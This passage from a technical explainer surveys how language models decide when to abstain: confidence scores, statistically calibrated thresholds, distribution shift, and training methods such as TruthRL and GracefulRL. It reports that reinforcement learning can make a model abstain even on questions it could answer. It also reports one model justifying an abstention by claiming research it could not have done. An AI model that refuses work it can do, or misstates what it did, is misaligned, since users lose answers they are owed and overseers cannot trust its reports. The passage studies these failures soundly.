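The confidence estimator that needs the least computation combines the probabilities the model has already calculated for each token of its answer. The result measures how likely the model was to produce those words, not how likely they are to be true. If a model could phrase a correct answer in five equally good ways, each phrasing gets a low probability.

A developer can also ask the model to rate its own confidence, which works even with models that return only text. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had 11 models list the information they needed for each of 817 multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence in each item from 0 to 1. A model answered only if its average rating was at least 0.9. Wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 8.9%, and the models still answered 87.6% of the questions.

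These ratings were crude. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered the share of questions answered by less than one percentage point, and Şenol warns that the threshold is not a calibrated probability. At a threshold of 0.9, 31% of the abstentions were on questions the model would have got wrong, and 69% were on questions it would have got right. Abstaining at that threshold was therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a right one does good.

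Agreement among repeated answers is often a better guide. The check that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA, which compares two answers, is a simple version. Semantic entropy usually compares more, for example ten. Software groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same, and in the simplest version calculates

−Σ p × ln p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. The score is 0 if all ten agree, 0.33 if one differs from the other nine, and 1.61 if they split into five pairs. Like the simpler check, it misses errors that the model makes every time, and it requires about ten times as much computation as a single answer.

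Finally, a developer can train a probe on the model's internal activity to tell right answers from wrong ones. This requires access to the model's internals and enough marked answers to train on.

The choice of estimator matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues compared estimators on nine combinations of model and question set, withholding the same number of answers each time. On average, 59% of the answers withheld because of low token probability were wrong, against 85% with semantic entropy. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, found that a probe let seven small models answer about 1.8 times as many arithmetic problems as token probabilities did at a lenient error target, and about 3.1 times as many at a stricter one. (Developers can also train a model to abstain by itself, instead of filtering its answers.)

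### Calibrating a threshold

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a method called CIC that turns any of these scores into a threshold. CIC uses the score only to rank answers.

1. The developer collects a calibration set, which consists of questions with known answers that played no part in building the model or the confidence score. The model answers them all, and the developer records each answer's score and whether it is right.
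2. For each of several thresholds fixed in advance, the developer counts the answers that the threshold would accept and the errors among them.
3. From these counts, the developer calculates an upper bound on the true error rate among accepted answers.
4. The developer keeps the most permissive threshold whose upper bound meets the target. If none does, CIC reports that the target is unattainable with this model and score.

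The third step allows for luck. Dong and Shinnou offer two formulas for the bound. With k errors among n accepted answers, the Hoeffding bound is

k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur with probability exactly δ. It takes more computation but is usually tighter when errors are rare.

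Suppose a threshold accepts 300 calibration answers, of which 9 are wrong, and the target error rate is at most 5%. The observed error rate is 3%. But if the true rate were 5%, a sample of 300 would contain 9 or fewer errors about 6.5% of the time, so the developer cannot rule out 5% with 95% confidence. The one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound is about 5.2%, so the threshold fails. With 8 errors, the bound would be 4.8% and the threshold would pass. It would also pass with 12 errors among 400 answers, although the observed rate is again 3%. The Hoeffding bound for 9 errors in 300 is much looser, at 10.1%.

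A developer who tries many thresholds has more chances to find one that passes by luck. CIC's proof corrects for this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each needs a 99.75% bound, which is about 6.9% for 9 errors in 300. The developer can avoid this correction by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to most permissive, and stopping at the first failure. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses this procedure, choosing the candidate thresholds on one half of the calibration data and testing them on the other.

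### Error achieved and questions answered

Dong and Shinnou tested CIC on seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using semantic entropy from ten answers. They divided each question set in half at random 100 times, calibrated on one half and tested on the other. These are the average results with the Clopper–Pearson bound for six of the models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning:

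| Model | Error when answering everything | Error, 5% target | Answered, 5% target | Splits with no threshold, 5% target | Error, 10% target | Answered, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 4.4% | 66% | 0 | 9.2% | 87% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 18.2% | 4.3% | 66% | 0 | 9.2% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 4.3% | 57% | 0 | 9.2% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.3% | 4.0% | 18% | 34 | 9.0% | 62% |
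| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 4.1% | 39% | 0 | 9.0% | 61% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 5.5% | 4% | 86 | 7.1% | 13% |

The seventh model, Vicuna-7B, had no threshold for the 5% target on any split. The shares of questions answered appear to leave out splits with no threshold. If those splits counted as zero, Qwen2.5-3B's share at the 5% target would be about 12%.

A more accurate model doesn't always answer more questions at a given error target. Llama-3.1-8B makes more errors than Qwen2.5-3B when both answer everything, but at the 5% target it answers at least twice as many questions, so its semantic entropy must be better at identifying safe answers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers, the models had lower error rates even before declining any questions. Qwen2.5-14B got only 8.8% wrong, so it could answer almost everything at a 10% target.

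The experiments are good evidence that CIC is useful, but they don't test its guarantee. The proof requires a fixed list of thresholds and a correction for how many are tested. In the experiments, Dong and Shinnou tried every score in the calibration set with no correction, and their published procedure keeps testing others after a threshold fails. They justify this by saying the error rate changes almost steadily with the threshold, which is an assumption about the data.

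The averages also don't show how often the error exceeded the target. For Qwen2.5-7B at the 10% target, the average error was 9.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If the results followed a bell curve, about one split in eight had a measured error above 10%. Chance variation in the test half accounts for some of these cases, so the guarantee may still have held.

The guarantee also depends on how accurately answers are marked. On TriviaQA, software counted an answer as right if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer. A wrong answer that passed this check would count as right both when the threshold was set and when it was tested.

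### What the guarantee leaves open

Vicuna-13B exceeded the 5% target in the few splits where it found a threshold. Balaji explains how this can happen under a valid guarantee. A guarantee with δ = 10% allows at most one calibration set in ten to produce a threshold that misses the target, and a calibration set that produces no threshold counts as a success. If only one set in ten produces a threshold at all, every one of those thresholds could be bad. In general,

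chance that a threshold is bad, given that there is one ≤ δ / chance of finding a threshold.

In one of Balaji's simulations, only 0.4% of calibration sets produced a threshold, and 69% of those thresholds gave an error rate above the target. A set could produce a threshold only if it happened to contain unusually few errors. The excess was typically small, at 4% to 12% of the target (an error rate of 10.4% to 11.2% for a 10% target).

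Small calibration sets make this more likely. Balaji calculates that with 20 thresholds and 90% confidence, meeting a 10% error target takes at least 51 accepted answers, even if none are wrong, and meeting a 5% target takes at least 104. His calibration sets had 67 to 158 problems. When he set the target at three quarters of the model's ordinary error rate, he found a threshold in at most a tenth of the draws for most combinations of model and score.

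Other methods guarantee the error rate only on average over all the calibration sets that a developer might have drawn, but a developer has just one. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), a study of reasoning models, the rate of wrong answers exceeded both main targets in 37% of 5,000 random divisions of the data. An average guarantee allows this, but a customer who wants the error rate below a limit would be dissatisfied. With more calibration data, the error rate varied less. For a 6.5% target on one problem set, its standard deviation fell from 2.6 percentage points with 50 calibration problems to 1.2 with 500.

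Even the average error rate can exceed the target. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, constructed a counterexample to an earlier method, LEC, which keeps the largest threshold that passes on the calibration data. As the threshold loosens, each additional right answer lowers the observed error rate and each wrong one raises it. The rate can therefore rise above the limit and then dip below it again, and choosing the last dip favours thresholds whose observed error rate is low by chance. The counterexample does not require any change in the questions.

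The meaning of an error guarantee also depends on whether the error rate is a share of all questions or only of those answered. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses agreement among repeated reasoning attempts as its confidence score and limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declines. A system that answers 20% of questions and gets a quarter of those wrong has a 5% error rate by this measure, but someone who receives an answer faces a 25% risk that it is wrong.

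### When the questions change

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, which roughly means that no one could tell if the calibration questions and the new ones were shuffled together. Out-of-range problems often break this assumption because the developer did not think to include that kind of problem among the calibration questions.

Suppose 5% of the answers accepted at a calibrated threshold are wrong. After launch, a fifth of accepted answers are to an unfamiliar kind of question, and 30% of those are wrong. The overall risk is then

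0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%.

The risk has doubled, although the model is as reliable as before on familiar questions. Even with a margin of safety, such as a 3% risk on familiar questions, the total would pass 5% once unfamiliar questions made up more than about 7% of accepted answers. Collecting more calibration questions of the familiar kind would tighten the upper bound without making it more relevant to unfamiliar ones.

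This would matter less if the model's confidence fell enough on unfamiliar questions for the threshold to filter out the errors. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a model to find answers in Wikipedia passages from a dataset called SQuAD, then tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other datasets, including news articles and trivia. The model's confidence fell on the unfamiliar questions, but not by enough. When it gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions but only 45% on the others.

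The researchers then trained a separate classifier to predict the model's errors from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. Its training examples included 1,600 questions from a third dataset, different from both SQuAD and the unfamiliar one in the test. This is how much each method could answer with 80% of its answers right:

| Confidence score | Questions answered at 80% accuracy |
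|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD and a third dataset | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 74.9% |

Most of the gain came from training a classifier at all, and including another kind of question added only 2.4 points. The benefit was larger when the third dataset resembled the unfamiliar one, such as when both contained questions about web snippets. Training on foreseeable kinds of question is therefore useful, but it does not prepare a system for every kind.

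These coverage figures come from the test questions themselves, so they show what a well-placed threshold could achieve. But a developer would have to set the threshold without knowing the answers to the unfamiliar questions. The classifier was also little use for recognising unanswerable questions, scoring 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for always giving the most common label.

Newer models have the same problem. Balaji calibrated thresholds on GSM8K, the arithmetic test, and applied them to other benchmarks. The error exceeded the target in 40 of 72 cases, all of them among the 45 where the model made more errors on the new benchmark than on GSM8K. A developer who knows that the new questions are harder therefore has good reason to expect the threshold to fail, even without knowing by how much.

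Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, found that thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers between datasets. These were demanding cases, because the model's ordinary error rate on the new data was above the target. Kotte also gives the least that any system must abstain in such a case. If it gets a share μ of all questions wrong and the target is α, it must decline at least

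(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them, even if it withholds nothing but errors. With an ordinary error rate of 24% and a target of 10%, this is 15.6%. A threshold that declines fewer questions than this cannot be meeting its target.

The developer can also break the guarantee by changing how the system picks its answers. Balaji had models generate 32 solutions to each problem and submit the one with the highest confidence score. This favours wrong solutions that happen to score well. In three of the four cases where there was a threshold to apply, the error rate rose to between 1.12 and 1.52 times the target, even though the questions were no different from those in the calibration set.

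### Guarantees for changing questions

A developer who knows something about the change can sometimes obtain a new guarantee. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) consider an operator who must keep the error rate below a target and answer at least a certain share of new questions. Their method uses marked old questions and unmarked new ones. It gives more weight to old questions of the kinds that have become more common, and does not approve any threshold if the data cannot support both requirements.

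In 1,024 simulated settings, no approved threshold broke either requirement. But the practical version, which has to estimate how the mix of questions has changed, approved a threshold in only 8 settings, while a version given the exact change approved a threshold in 583. The practical version approved no threshold when tested on a change from SQuAD to questions about news articles.

The method also assumes that the mix of questions can change but the chance of error on any particular question stays the same. Stale questions break this assumption because their right answers change while their wording does not.

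Saeed and colleagues say that no guarantee is possible for changes nobody has seen, so they measured how often certified thresholds failed. They tested small models that choose from a list of options, with changes such as new topics and requests that no option covered. When the confidence score was the model's highest probability, the error exceeded the 10% target in 5 to 15 of 27 tests, depending on the model. A score trained partly on two other kinds of question reduced this to 3 to 5 tests, which agrees with the experiment by Kamath and colleagues.

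A system can also adjust its threshold using feedback on which of its answers were wrong. Kotte found that this worked well when the questions changed gradually, cutting the rate of missed targets from 60% to 4%. When the questions changed abruptly, the method missed the target in the same 14 of 16 transfers as a fixed threshold, however large the adjustments. The method also needs someone to mark answers after launch, which is work that many companies use the system to avoid.

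Some changes can be detected without marking the model's answers. Saeed and colleagues compared how often the model chose each option in recent and earlier decisions. This detected 95% to 99% of cases where some categories had become much more or less common. When the comparison detects such a change, the developer should recalibrate, but it does not measure how high the error rate has become.

### What to publish with a threshold

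A developer who advertises an error guarantee should publish enough for a buyer to judge whether it applies to the buyer's questions:

- The target, the confidence level, whether errors are a share of answers or of all questions, and whether the guarantee covers the chosen threshold or only an average over calibration sets.
- The number of accepted calibration answers and the number of errors among them. "9 errors in 300" lets anyone recalculate the bound, while "3% error" does not.
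- How many thresholds the developer tried and in what order, and the error rate on separate test questions.
- Where the calibration questions came from, when the developer collected them and who or what marked the answers.
- How often repeated divisions of the data produced a threshold, and the error rate when they did. Balaji recommends both figures, because averages that include failed attempts can hide bad thresholds.
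- The share of questions answered and the error rate for each main kind of question, including at least one kind left out of calibration.
- The versions of the model and confidence estimator, and the number of answers generated per question, since a change to any of these calls for a new calibration.

The developer should also say how it will check the threshold after launch and what result would make it withdraw the guarantee. For example, it could mark a random sample of 300 accepted answers each month and recalibrate if 22 or more were wrong. If the true error rate were still 5%, chance alone would trigger a recalibration in just under 5% of months. If unfamiliar questions had pushed the rate to 10%, as in the example above, the first monthly check would have about a 95% chance of detecting the increase.

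## Training a model to abstain, or training it to answer and filtering afterwards

In selective answering, a calibrated threshold filters a model's answers without changing the model. In abstention training, the developer trains the model to choose between answering and saying that it doesn't know. Two studies from October 2026 seem to disagree about which is better. One offers a more stable way to train abstention. The other finds that an earlier form of abstention training helped mainly by improving the model's answers, which ordinary training also does.

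### A reward for abstaining

Both approaches use reinforcement learning, which makes a model's high-scoring replies more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave the model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. With this penalty of L = 1, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

TruthRL uses a training method called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of replies to each question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Replies with a positive result become more likely. An ordinary reward that gives −1 to everything except a right answer scores abstentions and wrong answers the same, so training doesn't favor one over the other. TruthRL's reward scores abstentions higher, so in a group with one wrong answer and one abstention, the abstention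 becomes more likely. In groups that also contained a right answer, the share of abstentions fell during training.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents to consult. They also tried other rewards for abstaining:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
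| Reward for right answers only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| TruthRL, −0.5 for abstaining | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 32% |
| TruthRL, 0 for abstaining | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |
| TruthRL, 0.5 for abstaining | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 24% |

The standard version of TruthRL produced 3.7 fewer right answers and 20.1 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than training for accuracy alone. On the questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained for accuracy was wrong on nearly all of them.

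Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but the best reward depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. They scored the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which also assumes L = 1. A reward of 0.5 makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, so it suits L = 3. At that penalty, the model trained with 0.5 scores about 3 points per 100 questions, while the standard version scores about −2.

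Some of the tendency to abstain carried over to other subjects. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, the model trained on CRAG made fewer errors than the original (12.7% against 16.3%) and abstained on only 2.7%. R-Tuning, an older method that trains on examples labelled "I don't know", led the same model to abstain on 91.3% of these problems.

### How training can silence a model

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action* that a reward like TruthRL's can teach a model to abstain on everything, including questions it could answer. If the model answers with probability a and most of its answers are wrong, answering loses points on average, so training lowers a. The size of each adjustment is proportional to a(1 − a), which shrinks as a approaches 0. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time.

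This would do no harm if the model decided about each question separately. But the same parameters affect its decisions on many questions, so losses on hard questions also make it less willing to answer easy ones. Once it has nearly stopped answering, the rewards it could earn on easy questions barely affect training, because the same tiny factor multiplies them.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, known as a KL penalty. Che and colleagues show that the penalty's pull back towards the original model contains the same factor a(1 − a) and fades at the same time. The developer may not notice that coverage is collapsing, because the average reward keeps rising from a negative number towards zero.

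GRPO can also cancel the effect of a large penalty for errors, because it subtracts the group's average from each reply's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group of four abstentions and one wrong answer, a penalty of 1 gives an average of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so the wrong answer gets an adjusted score of −2. A penalty of 9 gives an average of −1.8 and a standard deviation of 3.6, and the adjusted score is again −2. GRPO therefore trains a model that rarely answers as if every penalty were 1, which moves its threshold for answering to 50%, whatever threshold the developer intended.

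The proof covers simplified models. Che and colleagues extend it to some simplified models that write whole replies, but not to ordinary language models, which use the same parameters to write answers and refusals. They therefore also trained ordinary language models. Within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. A model with 7 billion parameters, which they trained only once, eventually resumed answering.

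TruthRL's results show that a model can be trained this way without collapsing into abstaining on every question, though collapse remains a risk. Without documents to consult, Qwen2.5-7B initially got 30.6% of the CRAG questions right and 48.1% wrong, so answering lost points on average. After training, it still answered about a third of the questions.

Che and colleagues recommend removing the option to abstain during training. The model must always answer and state its confidence, and the developer applies a threshold only when people use it. An existing method, RLCR, trains models in this way. Its reward is

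y − (y − q)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A wrong answer with 90% confidence scores −0.81, but a wrong answer with 10% confidence scores only −0.01. For any given answer, the model does best on average by stating its true chance of being right.

### An objective that keeps success in view

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still lets the model choose to abstain during training, but changes what the training maximises. Its method, GracefulRL, allows for any fallback, meaning a safe alternative to an attempt. A model can say "I don't know", undo its changes to a database or hand the task to another model.

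A success earns 1, a fallback c and an error 0, with c between 0 and 1. An attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above c, so c = 0.8 corresponds to L = 4. Instead of maximising the average reward, GracefulRL maximises

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error)).

The logarithms keep the training signal from fading when success becomes rare. As P(success) shrinks, each adjustment of the model changes it less. The slope of its logarithm is the slope of P(success) divided by P(success), which cancels this effect. In a simple model with three options, if P(success) has fallen to 0.1%, its slope is about 0.001 and the slope of its logarithm is about 1. The first term also falls without limit as P(success) approaches zero, so a model that always falls back scores extremely badly. Both terms fall without limit as P(error) approaches 1.

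The new objective doesn't always recommend the same behaviour as the reward, however. Suppose a model succeeds in a share q of its attempts at a problem and cannot tell its good attempts from its bad ones. If q is at least c, the objective is highest when the model always makes an attempt, as the reward requires. If q is lower, the objective is highest when the model makes an attempt with probability

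(1 − c) / (1 − q).

With c = 0.8 and a 10% chance of success, that is 22% of the time, although the reward would be highest if the model never tried.

The proof that the signal survives applies to the exact objective, which training can only estimate from a sample of attempts. If 1 of 64 attempts succeeds and the other 63 are fallbacks, GracefulRL with c = 0.4 gives the success about 97 times the weight of a fallback, compared with 2.5 times under the plain reward. But it can't give successes more weight if the sample contains none. In a maze experiment at c = 0.8, the method still collapsed into constant fallback with 16 or 32 attempts per update, but not with 64.

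The maze experiment tested the method on a small neural network, which could try to reach a goal within 50 steps or walk along a clear passage to a nearby safe square. Hitting a wall or running out of time counted as an error. With ordinary training, the result depended heavily on c. At c = 0.1 the network stopped using the safe square, at 0.2 it learned a little and then stalled, and from 0.3 upwards it soon went to the safe square every time. Networks trained with GracefulRL reached the goal more often and made fewer errors than those trained with two other methods designed to keep training from getting stuck.

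### Fewer errors in mathematics, but a third of answers still wrong

Arora and colleagues next trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They added one of five instructions to each problem, from "always attempt an answer" (c = 0) to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" (c = 0.8), and trained each model on all five. A user can therefore choose among five levels of caution without retraining the model.

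The most striking result was on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. When told always to try, the larger model gave wrong answers to 79.1% of the problems. With the most cautious instruction, it gave wrong answers to 8.9%, and its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

The study plots the success rates without listing them in a table, but these figures are enough to limit what they can be. If the model always answered when told to, it got 20.9% of the problems right:

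| AIME, 4-billion-parameter model | Told always to try | Told to avoid guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.9% | 17.8% |
| Wrong | 79.1% | 8.9% |
| Abstained | 0% | 73.3% |
| Share of answers that were wrong | 79% | 33% |

So about a third of the answers it still gave were wrong. If it sometimes abstained even when told to try, its success rates were lower than in the table and the share of wrong answers was higher.

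The cautious version is far better than the other for almost any purpose, since it gives 3.1 fewer right answers but about 70 fewer wrong ones. But at L = 4, the penalty corresponding to c = 0.8, it scores about −18 points per 100 problems, which is worse than the 0 a program would score by never answering. The model is worth using on AIME only if a wrong answer does less than twice as much harm as a right answer does good. Its training problems may have been easier, which would explain why it was not cautious enough on AIME.

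Ordinary training with the same kind of reward was again unstable. At c = 0.4, the smaller model learned to abstain on every training problem, while GracefulRL ended with 21% correct answers and 58% abstentions. Continually adjusting the fallback reward to the model's success rate caused the opposite failure. The larger model's abstention rate rose to about 30%, then suddenly fell below 0.5% after about 850 steps.

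GracefulRL also gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than RLCR with a threshold. However, RLCR's accuracy on AIME peaked after about 400 steps and then declined while its confidence scores improved, so part of GracefulRL's lead may come from solving problems better. The smaller RLCR model used only three confidence levels (0, 0.1 and 0.2), which left few places to set a threshold.

The trained models often gave a reason for abstaining. In one problem about marbles, the model found that the product of two whole numbers had to be 5/3, and sensibly abstained because it concluded that it had made a mistake. In another case, it cited the time it had already spent and claimed to have done research that it had no means of doing. The stated reasons are therefore weak evidence of what caused the model to abstain.

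### Beyond mathematics

Arora and colleagues tested whether the caution carried over to other subjects by giving the larger model 8,220 questions from AbstentionBench, which covers topics such as medicine, history and moral dilemmas. They measured F1, which combines recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained) with precision (the share of its abstentions that were appropriate). Average F1 rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of the same size, scored 0.590.

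The instructions clearly changed the model's behaviour outside mathematics, but a model can get a high F1 on this test without much judgement. About 45% of the questions were unanswerable, so a program that always abstained would have an F1 of about 0.62 on the pooled questions. That number is only roughly comparable with the reported figures, which are averages over 20 datasets. GracefulRL's prompts also offered "I don't know" as a reply, and the two models' abstentions were counted by different methods. Separate figures for needless and missed abstentions would show much more clearly how selective the model was.

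AbstentionBench may understate GracefulRL's success. GracefulRL trains models to abstain on questions that are too hard for them, but AbstentionBench counts an abstention as a mistake whenever the question has an answer.

### Minesweeper and actions that cannot be undone

An agent, a system that takes a series of actions, may do damage before it gives any answer. Arora and colleagues used the game Minesweeper as a simple example. The model had to uncover 30 safe squares on a board with six hidden mines. Uncovering a mine ended the game as an error, as did an invalid move. If the model ran out of turns without an error, the game counted as a fallback. These are the results on 500 new boards:

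| Training | Cleared the board | Error | Ran out of turns safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only (c = 0) | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% |
| Ordinary training, c = 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At c = 0.5, GracefulRL made the model safer and more successful. The model trained only to succeed made many more errors late in the game, when finishing on time had become unlikely and a safe move earned no reward. The researchers suggest that rewarding safe play led the other models to positions from which they could still win. The 10-point gain is too large to attribute to the choice of boards, but each row comes from a single training run, so another run might give a different result.

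Minesweeper also makes falling back unusually easy. The model can choose a square that is already uncovered, which uses a turn without changing the board. An agent halfway through moving a company's records to a new database may have no harmless fallback, since stopping could leave the records split between two systems. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable fallback can be hard to define, and they did not test agents that write software or work on long tasks.

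### Answering better or abstaining better

Zhang and colleagues ask how much of the benefit of abstention training comes from abstaining. A model trained to abstain usually has one coverage (the share of questions it answers) and one risk (the share of those answers that are wrong), while changing a filter's threshold can give it any coverage. To compare the two fairly, the researchers set the threshold so that the filter's coverage equals the trained model's, which they call matched coverage, and then compare the risks.

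At equal coverage, a method can have a lower risk for only two reasons. Its answers may be better, or it may be better at choosing which ones to withhold. The researchers express this as

risk = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) × D.

Here c is coverage, not the fallback reward, and r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. A is the net number of errors that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

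In their result for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, scaled to 1,000 questions, the original model gets 398 wrong. TruthRL and the filter both answer 727 questions and withhold 273. The filter, which uses semantic entropy (a measure of disagreement among repeated answers), removes 237 errors and leaves 161 among its 727 answers, a risk of 22.1%. TruthRL removes 235 errors by abstaining, and its training also corrects a net 45 answers, which leaves 118 errors and a risk of 16.2%.

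The same pattern held across three models and three sets of factual questions. On average, the original model would have been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those that semantic entropy withheld. TruthRL was no better than semantic entropy at choosing when to abstain, and its advantage came from better answers.

This suggested a simpler method, which Zhang and colleagues call TAPS. The developer trains the model only to answer correctly, then adds a filter. At the coverage TruthRL reached with its standard reward, average risk was 31.3% for the original model filtered by semantic entropy, 27.4% for TAPS with the same filter and 26.9% for TruthRL. TAPS had the lowest risk, 26.0%, when its filter was a probe that reads the model's internal activity.

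TAPS with a probe had 1.5 percentage points lower risk on average than three versions of TruthRL with different abstention rewards, and it won 17 of 27 comparisons. This is weak evidence that TAPS is better in general. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons were independent, TAPS would win at least 17 about 12% of the time. The evidence is even weaker because the comparisons are not independent, since the same nine pairs of model and question set appear three times.

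TAPS's wins also depend heavily on Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model tested. TAPS won all nine comparisons on that model, with risk about 5 points lower than TruthRL's. On the other two models it won 8 of 18, and its average risk was 0.3 points higher. The results support the claim that TAPS is about as good as TruthRL, and possibly better for reasoning models. All three models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all the questions have short factual answers, so larger models and longer tasks could give different results.

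### Control, cost and safe stopping

TAPS gives a developer much finer control over coverage than TruthRL does. The developer can change how many questions the system answers by moving the threshold, without further training. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, its coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set.

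The way GRPO scales rewards probably explains part of this. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation makes a small gap between their rewards count as much as a large one. Raising the abstention reward from −1 to −0.9 caused a sudden drop in coverage, even though answering should still be better than abstaining at −0.9 whenever the answer has more than a 5% chance of being right.

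GracefulRL shows that abstention training need not fix a model's coverage at one level, since the same model can learn several levels of caution. Its five levels still give much coarser control than a threshold. A developer who wants to guarantee a maximum error rate could calibrate the five levels as they would thresholds, but might find that none meets the target.

Filtering takes more computation at run time if it relies on generating several answers to the same question, as semantic entropy does, whereas a model trained to abstain generates only one reply. A probe adds little computation, but the developer has to refit it after training the model, because training for accuracy often weakened models' own confidence signals, especially in Llama-3.1-8B.

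A company that buys access to a model over the internet usually cannot retrain it or read its internal activity, so filtering by comparing repeated answers may be its only option. It should not release a model without this filter if the model was trained for accuracy alone, because that training nearly eliminated abstention in the TruthRL experiments.

For agents, training a fallback has a clearer advantage. A filter can hold back a written answer until someone has checked it, but withholding one action does not return a half-finished task to a safe state. Agreement among repeated attempts is also a poor guide to whether a move is safe when several moves are safe, as is often the case in Minesweeper. Small chances of error at each step also add up over a long task.

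Training alone doesn't make an agent safe enough for irreversible actions. Even the most cautious Minesweeper model made an error in 5.6% of games. A developer could train the agent to stop safely and also require a separate check before it deletes data or sends money.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with TruthRL and two other forms of abstention training, but not with GracefulRL, and they didn't test it on mathematics or agent tasks. Arora and colleagues compared GracefulRL with RLCR, whose training had hurt its accuracy, and not with a model trained for accuracy and paired with a strong filter, so they cannot say how much of GracefulRL's lead came from abstaining better.

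To match the cautious version of the 4-billion-parameter model on AIME, a filter would have to keep about 85% of the right answers the model gave when told always to try, and remove 89% of the wrong ones. If semantic entropy or a probe could do that, the case for TAPS would extend to mathematics. If neither could, GracefulRL would have taught the model something about its limits that those filters cannot recover from its answers or internal activity.

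## What people do when a system says it does not know

A filter or a well-trained model can keep some wrong answers from users, but how much this helps depends on what users do next. They may look elsewhere, ignore the warning or switch to a tool that always answers. Researchers have tested some of these reactions in controlled experiments, first with answers that express doubt and more recently with models that decline to answer.

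### Doubtful answers to medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer from memory. Participants could use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half of them were wrong.

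The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw no AI answers, and another saw answers that expressed no doubt. For the other two groups, half of the answers opened with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

| Group | Participants | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Desire to use the AI (1–5) |
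|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | – |
| AI, no doubt expressed | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| AI, first-person doubt | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |

(These are estimates from statistical models. The 58.4% in the first row is how often people reached the AI's answer without seeing it.)

First-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure", made people agree with the AI less and answer more questions correctly. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear", had effects in the same direction, but they were too small to rule out chance. The difference may arise because people who read first-person doubt more often blamed the AI's own limits, while those who read impersonal doubt more often blamed the question or conflicting sources.

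Most participants who saw the AI express doubt took it to mean that the AI could not answer properly. A few thought the AI was avoiding legal liability or trying to seem thoughtful, and people who believe either explanation have less reason to check the answer.

### When lower trust is a gain

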